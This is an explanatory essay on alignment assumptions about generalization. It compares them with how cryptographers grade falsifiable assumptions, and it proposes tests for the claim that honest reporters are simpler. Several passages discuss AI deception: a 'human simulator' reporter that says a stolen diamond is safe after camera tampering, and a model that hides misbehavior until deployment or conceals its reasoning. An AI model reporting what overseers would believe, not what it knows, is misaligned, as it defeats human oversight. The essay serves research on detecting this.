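# Assumptions about how AI systems generalize, and the alignment guarantees that would rest on them

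## Inductive biases and the guarantees that would rest on them

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure favor one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well. Inductive biases matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, because developers can train and test a system on only a small part of what it will later meet. Its behavior on the rest depends on these biases. Several hoped-for results in alignment would hold only if the biases are favorable.

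### Why data leave the answer open

Training data are the examples a system learns from, such as labeled images or questions with answers. A hypothesis is a candidate rule for turning inputs into outputs. In a neural network, each setting of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) defines one hypothesis. Training searches for a setting with low loss, which measures how badly the outputs miss the labels. The training distribution is the mix of situations the examples come from, and off-distribution behavior is what the system does on inputs that this mix would rarely or never contain.

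Suppose a task consists of 20 yes-or-no questions and a trainer has the right answers to 15 of them. A hypothesis that gets all 15 right can still answer the other five in 2^5 = 32 different ways. One more known answer cuts that to 16. The trainer could label all 20 questions, but nobody can label every possible photograph or conversation, so finite data always leave several hypotheses that fit equally well, and in practice an enormous number. Philosophers call this underdetermination. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that inductive biases, rather than the training loss, govern how a model acts on new kinds of input.

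More data of the same sort may not help either. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a cow detector whose training and test photographs all show cows in grassy fields. The detector may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. Cows and grass would still appear together in a million more photographs from the same fields, and in photographs held back from training, so neither set would distinguish a detector that recognizes cows from one that recognizes grass. This problem is common in real systems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics, where models with equally strong scores on held-out data behaved very differently in deployment.

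The version that worries alignment researchers most comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In its example, an AI system guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show, and its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers. The reporter may become a direct translator, which answers from the predictor's model of the world, or a human simulator, which answers as a human who saw only the camera footage would. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two agree on every training question and have identical loss. Their answers differ when somebody steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so well that no human could tell. The direct translator then reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.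 People cannot label these scenes, so ordinary labeling will not separate the two.

The no-free-lunch theorems, two results from the 1990s and after, make the need for a bias precise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues describe them in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). One theorem shows that every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right on average over all possible yes-or-no classification problems. The other shows that for every learner there is some task on which it will very probably do badly while a different learner does perfectly.

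Some learning methods can be justified, but only conditionally on assumptions. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that many standard algorithms take as an input a model, which states what the user is prepared to assume, and that one can prove such an algorithm does well relative to that model.

### Description length and the odds between two hypotheses

The most common inductive bias in alignment arguments is a preference for simplicity. The usual measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to specify a hypothesis. The textbook version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces the hypothesis.

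A learner can turn this into a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, by making that probability proportional to 2^(-length), so that each extra bit halves it. The same rule applies to writing a program by flipping a coin for each bit, where the chance of producing a particular 30-bit program is 2^(-30). Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, uses a prior of this family, the Solomonoff prior, as the formal counterpart of Occam's razor.

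Now take two hypotheses, h1 and h2, and some data D. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the data arrive:

P(h1 | D) / P(h2 | D) = [P(D | h1) / P(D | h2)] × [P(h1) / P(h2)]

The first bracket compares how well the hypotheses fit. If they fit equally well it equals 1 and drops out. What remains is the ratio of the priors:

P(h1 | D) / P(h2 | D) = 2^(-length of h1) / 2^(-length of h2) = 2^(length of h2 − length of h1)

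If h1 is 10 bits shorter, the odds in its favor are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. These odds don't change with more data, as long as both hypotheses continue to fit it equally well. This is why the question of which reporter is simpler has attracted so much attention. A difference of ten bits, little more than a single typed character, would be close to decisive between the two, even if the human simulator were the shorter one.

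The formula is easy to over-read because "equally well" is a strict condition. If the people labeling the diamond scenes make a mistake that the human simulator predicts almost with certainty, and the direct translator gives that mistake a 1% chance, that one label multiplies the odds by about 100 in the simulator's favor. Two such labels multiply them by about 10,000, which more than cancels a 10-bit lead (a factor of 1,024).

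The odds also compare only two hypotheses at a time. If 1,024 different bad hypotheses all fit the data and each is 10 bits longer than the good one, together they are as probable as the good one. An argument that honesty is simpler than one particular rival is therefore much weaker than an argument that training will produce honesty.

Simplicity also depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which matters little when the complexities are large. But the constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other, which can be far more than 10 bits, so a hypothesis that is 10 bits simpler than its rival in one language may be more complex in another. Anyone who claims that honest reporting is "simpler" therefore needs to say which language they mean. For neural networks, the relevant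 language is whatever the architecture and training procedure make easy to express, and whether training behaves anything like the 2^(-length) prior is an empirical question.

### The parts of a conditional guarantee

A conditional guarantee is a proof that a system has a particular property if a particular assumption holds. To be useful, it must specify the class of systems it covers, the training procedure, the assumption, the property, and the error it tolerates.

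Description length itself yields a simple example. Goldblum and colleagues combine the prior with a standard theorem to bound how much worse a classifier does on new examples than on its n training examples. If K is the classifier's description length in bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new examples ≤ error in training + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For a classifier described in 1,000 bits, with 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.06. The class of systems is every classifier with a description of that length, produced by any training procedure. The property is an error rate at most six percentage points above the training error rate, and the tolerated error includes a 1% chance that the bound fails. The assumption is that the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones. The bound no longer applies when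 this assumption is violated, as it is by a cow on sand.

Most of what alignment needs lies outside theorems of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua try to extend them by treating requirements the way learning theory treats examples. Their framework has a large population of specific requirements, each with its own loss, distribution of situations and threshold for acceptable performance. A developer trains a system on some of the requirements, then tests it on fresh ones to estimate how much worse it does across the population than on the training requirements. By their simplest theorem, an estimate accurate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 fresh examples, whatever the system is and however its developer trained it. The guarantee depends on the assumption that somebody can draw requirements independently from a population that represents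 what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing such requirements remains an open problem.

The error a guarantee tolerates needs as much scrutiny as the assumption it rests on. AISI describes proofs about prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which one AI system breaks an argument into steps and another estimates how likely each step is to be right. The proofs establish a property such as honesty in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that makes a million decisions may fail in a thousand of them. That error rate might be acceptable for summarizing documents, but it is not acceptable where a single failure could cause large-scale harm. Some oversight proofs also describe an equilibrium between the systems in training, so applying them requires the further assumption that training gets close enough to that equilibrium.

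Kosoy argues that a proof with so many conditions is still useful because it reduces the problem to becoming confident in the assumptions, whereas an informal argument may hide a gap at any step. This seems right, provided that people then examine the assumptions. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay on hidden premises in the field, warns that it is "not an argument, just a wish" to pick a bound on an AI system's abilities because it makes a theorem provable, and then trust that the bound will hold.

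### Why a shared assumption is worth more

Cryptography has relied on conditional guarantees for decades. Most of its security proofs are reductions, which show that anyone who could break the system could also solve some problem that researchers believe to be hard. It matters exactly which problem that is. *On the Semantic Security of NTRU* (2025) points out that RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relies on the hardness of a problem that is related to factoring large numbers but that nobody has shown to be equivalent to it. People often say instead that RSA is secure because factoring is hard.

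Cryptographers derive many results from a few shared assumptions. Barak (2017), in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, gives the central example, the conjecture that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. From that conjecture alone, cryptographers have derived digital signatures, pseudorandom generators, schemes for committing to a secret value, and proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, complained that the field was moving away from this practice by adding many new assumptions, often complex and sometimes hard to separate from the constructions that used them.

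Sharing an assumption among several results brings it more scrutiny, but doesn't reduce the expected number of failures. If ten results each rest on a separate assumption with a 90% chance of being true, one result fails on average. If all ten rest on a single assumption with a 90% chance, one still fails on average, but either all ten hold or all ten fail. Ten groups with a stake in one conjecture will attack it from more directions than one group attacking its own, and every experiment or failed attack bears on all ten results. An assumption made for a single result may survive only because nobody else had a reason to examine it.

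In October 2026, two widely used assumptions in a neighboring field were refuted. For years, computer scientists had argued that various problems have no fast algorithm by reducing to them from two problems assumed to be hard, 3SUM (deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero) and all-pairs shortest paths. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hardness hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered. Fischer (2026) reports in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that a large body of conditional results became vacuous, although the reductions remain correct. But because those results were stated with their assumptions, researchers could tell which ones had lost their support.

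### Four conjectures about generalization

Alignment researchers have not agreed on a list of assumptions to play this role. The four candidates here come from largely separate lines of work, and other researchers might well choose different ones.

One assumption is that honest reporting is simpler than imitating human judgment. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the hope that a model trained only on questions people can answer reliably would learn to report what it has worked out, and would keep doing so on questions where nobody can check its answers.

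A second conjecture is that strong models understand what weak supervisors meant, and so can do better than the flawed labels they learn from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a strong model may already have the relevant knowledge, so the supervisor only needs to draw it out.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts, including the ones humans use. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* explains that, if this is true, people could specify what they care about using concepts an AI system would already have.

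Many theorems about learning agents assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a run of coin flips to show that without realizability, a learner's predictions may never settle on the truth, however long it observes.

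## How cryptography sorts its assumptions by how they could be refuted

Nobody has proved any of these four conjectures about generalization, and proofs may be a long way off. A more realistic question is whether researchers would find out if one were false. Cryptographers classify their own assumptions by how they could be refuted, and their classification could serve as a model for conjectures about AI.

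### Whether the assumption is weaker than the conclusion

In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003), a cryptographer named Alice tells her colleague Bob about a new signature scheme, a method of signing messages so that nobody else can forge the signature. Bob asks what assumption its security rests on. Alice has designed two new mathematical functions for the scheme, and she assumes that someone who has seen many signed messages will still find it hard to produce a valid signature on a new one. This assumption nearly restates the claim that her scheme is secure, so deriving security from it proves almost nothing.

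A security proof shows that either the system is secure or the proof's assumption is false. Naor points out that this is little help in deciding whether to use the system if nobody could demonstrate that the assumption is false. Naor therefore grades assumptions by how difficult that demonstration would be. Someone would make it by solving a public challenge, a puzzle that anybody may attempt and that somebody could solve if the assumption were false.

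Each assumption has three parameters: the size n of the problem, the time t available to an attacker, and a probability of success ε. The factoring assumption, for example, is that no algorithm running in time t can factor a random product of two n-bit primes with probability greater than ε.

Turning an assumption into a challenge requires a way to generate random puzzles, called the challenge distribution, and a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed solutions, called the verifier. A program that solves the puzzles is a falsifier. An attacker may interact with the system, for instance by requesting signatures on messages of its choice, but a falsifier receives each challenge once and can't ask questions about it. An attacker refutes the assumption by succeeding slightly more often than ε, which might be one time in a million, but a falsifier has to convince the public, so it must succeed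 with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. Any falsifier must also yield an attacker who breaks the assumption, so that solving the challenge counts as evidence against it.

Naor's three classes differ in how much work the challenge may take. "Polynomial" here means growing no faster than some fixed power.

| Class | Time to generate a challenge | Time to check a solution | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
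| Efficiently falsifiable | Polynomial in n, log(1/ε) and log(1/δ) | The same | Factoring |
| Falsifiable | May also grow with 1/ε | May also grow with 1/ε | RSA |
| Somewhat falsifiable | As for efficiently falsifiable | May grow with 1/ε and with the falsifier's running time | Difference RSA |

The gap between log(1/ε) and 1/ε is enormous. If ε is 2^(-40), the first is 40 and the second is about a trillion.

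A single random product of two primes would be a poor challenge for factoring. Suppose ε is one in a million and some algorithm can factor two in every million such products. The assumption is then false, but the falsifier will almost always fail, because the published number will almost never be one the algorithm can factor. Publishing millions of numbers would solve this but would make the challenge huge. Naor instead publishes a hash function, which maps long numbers to shorter scrambled ones, and a single target value. The falsifier has to find any two n-bit primes whose product hashes to that value. Millions of products do, probably including some the algorithm can factor, so the falsifier can list them and try each in turn. The verifier only has to multiply two numbers, hash the result and check that the factors are prime.

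This trick does not seem to work for RSA. Solving an RSA puzzle means taking a product N of two primes, an exponent e and a number s, and finding a number whose e-th power leaves remainder s when divided by N. A solution does not prove that N has the right form, as finding its two prime factors would. The challenger therefore has to generate about 1/ε proper puzzles and ask for a solution to any one of them.

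In Difference RSA, the attacker must find two numbers whose e-th powers differ by a given amount modulo N, after seeing many other pairs with this property. The attacker chooses one number in each of those pairs and receives the other. A published puzzle can't include these replies in advance because they depend on the attacker's choices, so the verifier has to run the falsifier's program about 1/ε times and answer its requests along the way. Naor considers this a last resort.

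This gives Bob an answer. The claim "this signature scheme is secure" is itself somewhat falsifiable, so Alice has made progress if her assumption belongs to a better class than that. Any scheme whose security follows from the hardness of factoring meets this standard, but many widely used ciphers do not. AES, for example, is several orders of magnitude faster than ciphers with a proof based on factoring, but its security seems to rest on no assumption simpler than the claim that AES is secure.

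A class indicates how people could learn that an assumption is false, not how likely it is to be false. Naor acknowledges that the classification ignores the history of attempts to break an assumption, which is a major reason for adopting one. If A implies B, B need not belong to A's class, because refuting A leaves open whether B is true.

### Knowledge of exponent

Some assumptions fit none of the three classes. Naor's main example is knowledge of exponent, which concerns arithmetic with remainders. A small version uses the numbers 2 and 8 and keeps only remainders after division by 23. 8 is 2^3, but the exponent 3 is kept secret. The task is to output a pair of numbers of the form (2^z, 8^z). An easy way is to pick a z, such as 4, and raise both numbers to that power, which gives (16, 2). With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a feasible way to recover z from the pair, but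 whoever produced the pair this way knows z.

The assumption is that there is essentially no other way to produce such pairs. Formally, for every program that outputs them, there is another program, called an extractor, that outputs the same pairs together with z. Cryptographers call this a knowledge assumption because they say a program "knows" a secret if an extractor can recover it.

Suppose a critic thinks the assumption is false and writes a program that prints valid pairs by some unusual method. Whoever chose the secret exponent can check the pairs. But to refute the assumption, the critic also has to show that no extractor exists for this program, and there are infinitely many candidates. Failing to find one, even after years, doesn't show that there are none, so a challenger who ran the program would not know whether the critic had won.

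*Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* (Gentry and Wichs, 2010) later defined an assumption as falsifiable if it can be stated as an interactive game between an attacker and an efficient challenger who can decide whether the attacker won. This definition is broader than one that requires a published puzzle, because the challenger can answer requests during the game. Difference RSA and the security of a signature scheme therefore qualify, but knowledge of exponent still doesn't.

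Gentry and Wichs then proved that no black-box reduction can establish the security of any system of short non-interactive arguments from any falsifiable assumption. A black-box reduction, the usual kind, treats the supposed attacker as a sealed device that receives inputs and returns outputs. In a short non-interactive argument, a single brief message convinces a reader that a statement is true. For example, the message might show that a long computation gave a certain result, while being far shorter than a record of the computation. Cheating is possible in principle but should take an infeasible amount of computing.

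The theorem means that anyone who wants a security proof for these systems must either accept a non-falsifiable assumption or find a different kind of proof. It does not show that the systems are insecure. According to Lipmaa and Pavlyk's *Gentry-Wichs Is Tight*, the theorem applies only when the message is short, the statements come from a hard problem, and the system must resist a cheater who picks the false statement after seeing the public setup. Cryptographers have built systems from falsifiable assumptions by giving up short messages or by restricting themselves to easier problems. For practical purposes, many prefer to keep the short messages. Lipmaa and Pavlyk write that the most popular argument systems of this general kind rest on non-falsifiable assumptions, and that longer arguments are too inefficient for uses such as cryptocurrencies.

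### Independence from the construction

The game definition would not have helped Bob much, because Alice's assumption meets it. A challenger can hand out signatures and then check whether an attacker has forged a new one. The complaint against her assumption is that nobody would have a reason to study it except to evaluate her scheme.

Goldwasser and Kalai address this complaint. Their classification builds on Naor's work, but its guiding principle is that a hardness assumption should be independent of the cryptographic constructions it supports. Factoring, for example, would be the same problem, and mathematicians would still work on it, if nobody had designed a signature scheme.

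In *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, a set of remarks for a 2013 panel, Goldreich makes the more basic request that theorists write "we can do X, assuming A", never just "we can do X". Goldreich pictures the field as a graph with arrows from assumptions to what they make possible, where some arrows start from several assumptions. Goldreich regards proofs in idealized models, such as those that treat a hash function as perfectly random, as only sanity checks. A design that fails in the ideal model is certainly bad, but one that passes may still be insecure. Goldreich accepts that engineers who need a working system now will have to choose assumptions by other standards, including cost.

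### How a knowledge assumption was refuted

An assumption outside all of Naor's classes can still be refuted, and one was in 2004. Hada and Tanaka had used two knowledge assumptions to construct a zero-knowledge protocol with only three messages. Such a protocol convinces somebody that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In *The Knowledge-of-Exponent Assumptions and 3-Round Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, Bellare and Palacio called these assumptions KEA1 and KEA2 and showed that KEA2 is false if another standard assumption is true.

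KEA2 concerns programs that receive g, g^a, g^b and g^(ab), but not a or b, and must output two numbers C and Y such that Y = C^b. The two obvious ways to do this are to pick some c and output either C = g^c and Y = (g^b)^c, or C = (g^a)^c and Y = (g^(ab))^c. KEA2 is the assumption that these are the only ways, so an extractor can always recover a c such that either C = g^c or C = (g^a)^c.

But a program can also multiply the numbers it received:

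C = g × g^a = g^(1+a)

Y = g^b × g^(ab) = g^(b(1+a)) = C^b

This is a valid pair. Suppose this program has an extractor. If it returns a c with g^c = C, then c = 1 + a, so a = c − 1. If it returns a c with (g^a)^c = C, then ac = 1 + a, so a = 1/(c − 1). Either way, anyone running the extractor can compute a from g^a. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. If they are right, the extractor doesn't exist and KEA2 is false.

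Bellare and Palacio showed that any extractor would solve a problem thought to be unsolvable in practice, so they didn't have to examine the infinitely many possible extractors. Their refutation has to assume that discrete logarithms are hard, because if they were easy, an extractor could compute c and KEA2 would be true. Hada and Tanaka's result also assumed that discrete logarithms are hard, so its assumptions could not all be true together.

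The multiplication is so simple that Bellare and Palacio were surprised nobody had noted it before. They repaired the result with a new assumption, KEA3, under which the extractor may return two exponents, one for g and one for g^a. They also fixed a separate bug in the protocol that let a dishonest prover cheat. They found no weakness in KEA1, which is essentially the knowledge-of-exponent assumption described above. KEA3 is just as hard to test publicly as KEA2 was, so an error in it would be no easier to find.

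### Refutations in 2026

Factoring has had a public challenge since 1991, when the company RSA published a list of products of two secret primes and offered cash prizes for the factors. The prizes ended well over a decade ago, but people kept working on the numbers. RSA-250, which has 250 digits, was factored in February 2020 and remained the record until RSA-260 was factored. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) dates that factoring to September 3, 2026.

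Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced that result by posting a 130-digit number and the words "divides RSA-260". Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, reports that Lu at first said almost nothing about his method beyond a possibly joking reference to pencil and paper. Anyone could still confirm the result with a single division. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the slightly larger RSA-896, whose name gives its length in bits. Weis published both factors in *RSA-896* (2026), so checking them takes one multiplication.

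These records bear on particular values of n and t and do not refute the general assumption that factoring is hard. Someone has now factored RSA-260, and *New RSA number factored* estimates that a key of that size, 862 bits, is about as hard to break as a 74-bit symmetric key. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judges that conventional computers still cannot break the 2,048-bit keys in common use. An old public challenge is useful even while the assumption survives, because each solved puzzle shows how large the numbers need to be.

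The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, both refuted in October 2026, belong to complexity theory, not cryptography, and their refutations took a different form. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm can decide whether three of n numbers sum to zero in time n^c for any c below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis was the same claim about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network, but with c below 3. A single faster algorithm refutes either hypothesis, and *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* gives algorithms with exponents 1.9992 and 2.9995.

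No experiment would have revealed this, because on a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, and the new algorithm's fixed overhead far exceeds that saving. The refutation is a mathematical proof, and Claude verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The discovery came after an Anthropic employee asked an internal research model to look into open problems in the theory of cryptography. These included some constructions that assume a related problem is hard to solve, that of finding a group of points in a network whose connections have weights that sum to zero. The model was asked to verify and improve the constructions. Instead, in a session with no human input, it found an algorithm that undermines their assumption.

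Before that, the evidence for the two hypotheses had looked good. Decades of work on both problems had produced only minor savings, and many researchers regarded a third problem, to which both reduce, as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar methods without success. Yet in November 2026, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different fast algorithm for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain and relies on simple subtraction tricks. Earlier attempts had failed more because of the approaches people tried than because the problem was very deep.

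Alman and Vassilevska Williams consider the refutation a success for their field because the hypotheses "were made to be tested". It immediately led to faster algorithms for problems that researchers had proved equivalent to 3SUM or shortest paths, but not for problems they had only shown to be at least as hard. One problem in the second group is deciding whether any three of n points in a plane lie on a line, for which the fastest known algorithm still takes time proportional to n^2.

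## What would refute an assumption about how AI systems generalize

Anyone who wanted to refute the 3SUM hypothesis knew they had to produce an algorithm whose running time has an exponent below 2. No comparable test exists for the claim that honest reporting is simpler than imitating people, or for the claim that strong models understand what weak supervisors meant. Before anyone can refute these claims, somebody has to specify what would count as a counterexample and how other people could recognize one.

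### From public challenges to training runs

Naor's scheme, with its puzzle generator and verifier, partly applies to conjectures about generalization. The generator would produce a training task and test questions unlike those in training. A critic would train a model on the task by the method the conjecture covers, and the verifier would score the model's answers. The conjecture is false if models generalize badly more often than it allows. Naor's parameters roughly correspond to model size, training compute, and the error rate the conjecture allows.

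The scheme fails because the verifier needs the right answers, and these conjectures matter most for questions whose answers nobody knows. Anyone can check the factors of a number by multiplying them, but checking an answer about a stolen diamond requires knowing where the diamond is.

A skeptic may also be unable to tell how a model was trained. A critic can publish the weights of a model that answers dishonestly, and other people can run it with little compute. But the critic might have trained the model to fail on purpose, and a skeptic has to repeat the training to rule that out. The work of checking therefore grows with the critic's own work, much as it does for Difference RSA, where the verifier has to rerun the falsifier's program.

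### Four questions

These difficulties suggest four questions to ask about any conjecture of this kind:

1. Are its quantifiers stated, and its measure of simplicity or similarity?
2. Can a tester generate cases whose truth the tester knows and the supervisor does not?
3. Can a third party check the result cheaply?
4. Does a result at a scale researchers can reach bear on the systems the guarantee is for?

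One bad model refutes a claim about every model, but testing a claim about most models requires a sample from a defined population. The measure of simplicity also needs to be defined carefully. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) draws on a theory of Bayesian learning in which learning can favor a simpler, less accurate solution over an accurate but more complex one. A conjecture that ranks only the solutions that fit the data perfectly would leave out the simpler solution.

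Test cases are easy to find for some failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures that benchmarks can score, such as deception and sycophancy. They distinguish these from eliciting latent knowledge, which they describe as hard to supervise. To study it, a tester has to withhold the answer from the supervisor. In a simulated vault, for example, the software records where the diamond is, but the people labeling the scenes see only the camera footage. Applying the results to cases where nobody knows the answer requires a further assumption about generalization.

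*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a useful toy example of whether alignment can be checked quickly. A system outputs 1 for every number between 0 and 1 that lies above its threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically on every test outside the gap between those values. Agarwal concludes that no fast procedure can approve every aligned system and never approve a misaligned one. But a single test at 0.05 would tell these two systems apart, and so would reading the threshold directly, so the argument applies to testers who see only outputs and don't know where to look. A separate argument, based on the hardness of verifying neural networks, covers testers who can read the weights, but it concerns the worst case. People testing for honest reporting do know roughly where to look, because they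 can use scenes where somebody has tampered with the camera.

Scale may be the hardest of the four. The best methods in the experiments by Chen and colleagues still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. That is encouraging, but a guarantee for much more capable systems would have to hold across a much larger gap. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment because smarter machines will work in settings less and less like their training. Good behavior in current models doesn't settle the matter either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

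Unless a conjecture about "sufficiently capable" models specifies a threshold of capability, its defenders can blame any failure on the model being too weak.

### Making "honest reporters are simpler" testable

As a slogan, "honest reporters are simpler" excludes no observation. It becomes testable in stages.

A test can start with a fixed family of predictors, such as all networks of up to a billion weights that a published recipe trains to predict the camera footage from a simulated vault. A tester who knows where the diamond is can then test whether a given predictor has a direct translator. Training a reporter on true labels, including labels for tampered scenes, may produce one, which anyone can then try on new scenes. But the existence of a direct translator doesn't show that it is simpler than a human simulator.

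For that, the conjecture needs a measure of complexity. Let it be length in bits, in a fixed programming language that gives the reporter access to the predictor's internal values and limits how long it may run. (Without a time limit, no general method can find the shortest program.) For a predictor M, define two lengths:

H(M) = length of the shortest reporter that fits the training labels and answers truthfully on tampered scenes

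S(M) = length of the shortest reporter that fits the training labels and answers as a human who saw only the footage would

The conjecture is now that H(M) < S(M). Any working reporter puts an upper limit on one of these lengths. If a critic writes a human simulator in 400 bits, S(M) is at most 400. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because there might be a direct translator of 399 bits, and there are far too many programs of that length to try them all.

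A conjecture of this kind is easier to refute if it includes a margin. Suppose it says that H(M) + 100 ≤ S(M) for at least 95% of the predictors in the family. If a critic finds a 130-bit human simulator for one predictor, the inequality implies that this predictor has a direct translator of at most 30 bits. There are only about two billion programs that short, and a computer can test them all. The limit is not absurdly low, because in a language designed for the purpose, 30 bits are enough to pick one of half a billion internal values and specify whether a positive number there means yes or no. If no program works, the inequality fails for that predictor, and if it fails for well over 5% of a large random sample, the conjecture is false for the family.

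The test is weaker for longer programs. If the human simulator were 5,000 bits long, the conjecture would imply a direct translator of at most 4,900 bits, and nobody could search through all the candidates. Failing to find one would be evidence against the conjecture but would not refute it.

Comparing lengths doesn't settle which reporter training produces without the additional claim that training favors the shorter one. A tester can check the outcome directly by training reporters from 100 random starting points and counting the direct translators. If the conjecture predicts at least 95 and only 40 appear, then either the comparison of lengths is wrong or training doesn't favor the shorter reporter. This is probably the easiest test to run. But a good count covers only the kinds of scene that the tester could label, and simplicity was appealing because it gave a reason to expect the same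 result on scenes the tester can't label.

### Claims about every capable model

To support a guarantee for systems that nobody has built yet, one might make the broader assumption that for every capable model M there exists a short reporter R that truthfully reports what M knows. This has the same form as the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, with the reporter in place of the extractor. To refute it, a critic would again have to prove that something does not exist, in this case a short, truthful reporter for some capable model. Limiting reporters to 1,000 bits makes the number of candidates finite, but there are still more than 2^1000 of them, too many to check one by one.

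If no reporter can recover a fact, a defender can also reply that the model never "knew" it, which would make the claim true by definition. Cryptographers avoid part of this problem because whoever chose the secret exponent can check that a pair is valid. The counterpart here would be independent evidence that the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, such as a correct forecast of what the camera will show after somebody undoes the tampering.

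The claim about every capable model is open to an attack like the one on KEA2, whose extractor would have had to solve a problem thought to be infeasible. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that most cryptographers believe any program, including a neural network, can be obfuscated so that nobody who examines the code can feasibly learn more than how it responds to inputs. An obfuscated model might still have a short honest reporter, since the reporter could contain a secret key of a few hundred bits, but nobody could find that reporter by studying the weights.

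The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, hopes to get around this by recording structure in the model as it forms during training. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a version of this hope, called the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm that receives the same random seed and takes about as long to run. Its explanation should allow an estimate of the network's average output at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs for the same time. This is more useful than claiming only that an explanation exists, because it limits how long it takes to find one. But it still has the form of a knowledge assumption and would be just as awkward to refute.

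One response is to weaken the assumption, for instance to the claim that most models produced by ordinary training have simple honest reporters. A model that somebody obfuscated by hand would then not refute it. Whether the weaker claim is enough depends on the guarantee that rests on it. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* acknowledges that a contrived example of two mechanisms that nobody can feasibly tell apart might interest only theorists, but treats the possibility as important for the Center's own work. A developer who wants protection against models that conceal their reasoning can't simply assume that such models are rare.

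### Where the comparison with cryptography fails

Cryptographers usually assume that no efficient attack exists, while a conjecture about generalization is a claim about what a particular training procedure will produce. The conjecture is easier to test in one respect, because an experimenter only has to run the procedure and examine the result, whereas a cryptanalyst has to invent an attack. But the result is direct evidence only about that procedure. Factoring is the same problem it was in 1991, so failed attempts to do it quickly have accumulated into serious evidence that it is hard. Developers keep changing architectures and training methods, and after each change someone has to ask whether the old experiments still apply.

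Cryptographers can also sometimes prove that random instances of a problem are as hard as the hardest ones. Discrete logarithms are an example. Suppose someone wants to find a from g^a. They pick a random number r and multiply:

g^a × g^r = g^(a+r)

The result is a random instance of the problem, whatever a was. A program that solves random instances returns a + r, and subtracting r gives a. If even one instance is hard for a given g, then random ones are too, so a public challenge made of random instances tests the whole assumption.

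Nobody knows a reduction like this for generalization. It would have to replace a question that people can't check with questions they can, so that truthful answers to those questions guarantee a truthful answer to the original. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, describes alignment as a problem of generalizing beyond the training distribution and complains that there are hardly any theorems about it. An aligned model and a model that deliberately delays misbehavior until after deployment may give the same answers in testing.

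Failures may also settle less than they do in cryptography, because defenders can narrow a conjecture after each one. This happened recently at ARC. The matching sampling principle requires estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means derived from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of the word. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) recount looking for a fully formal substitute and conjecturing that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than sampling. The squared error of an average over n random samples shrinks like 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite. They conjectured that a better estimator could always make the corresponding sum finite.

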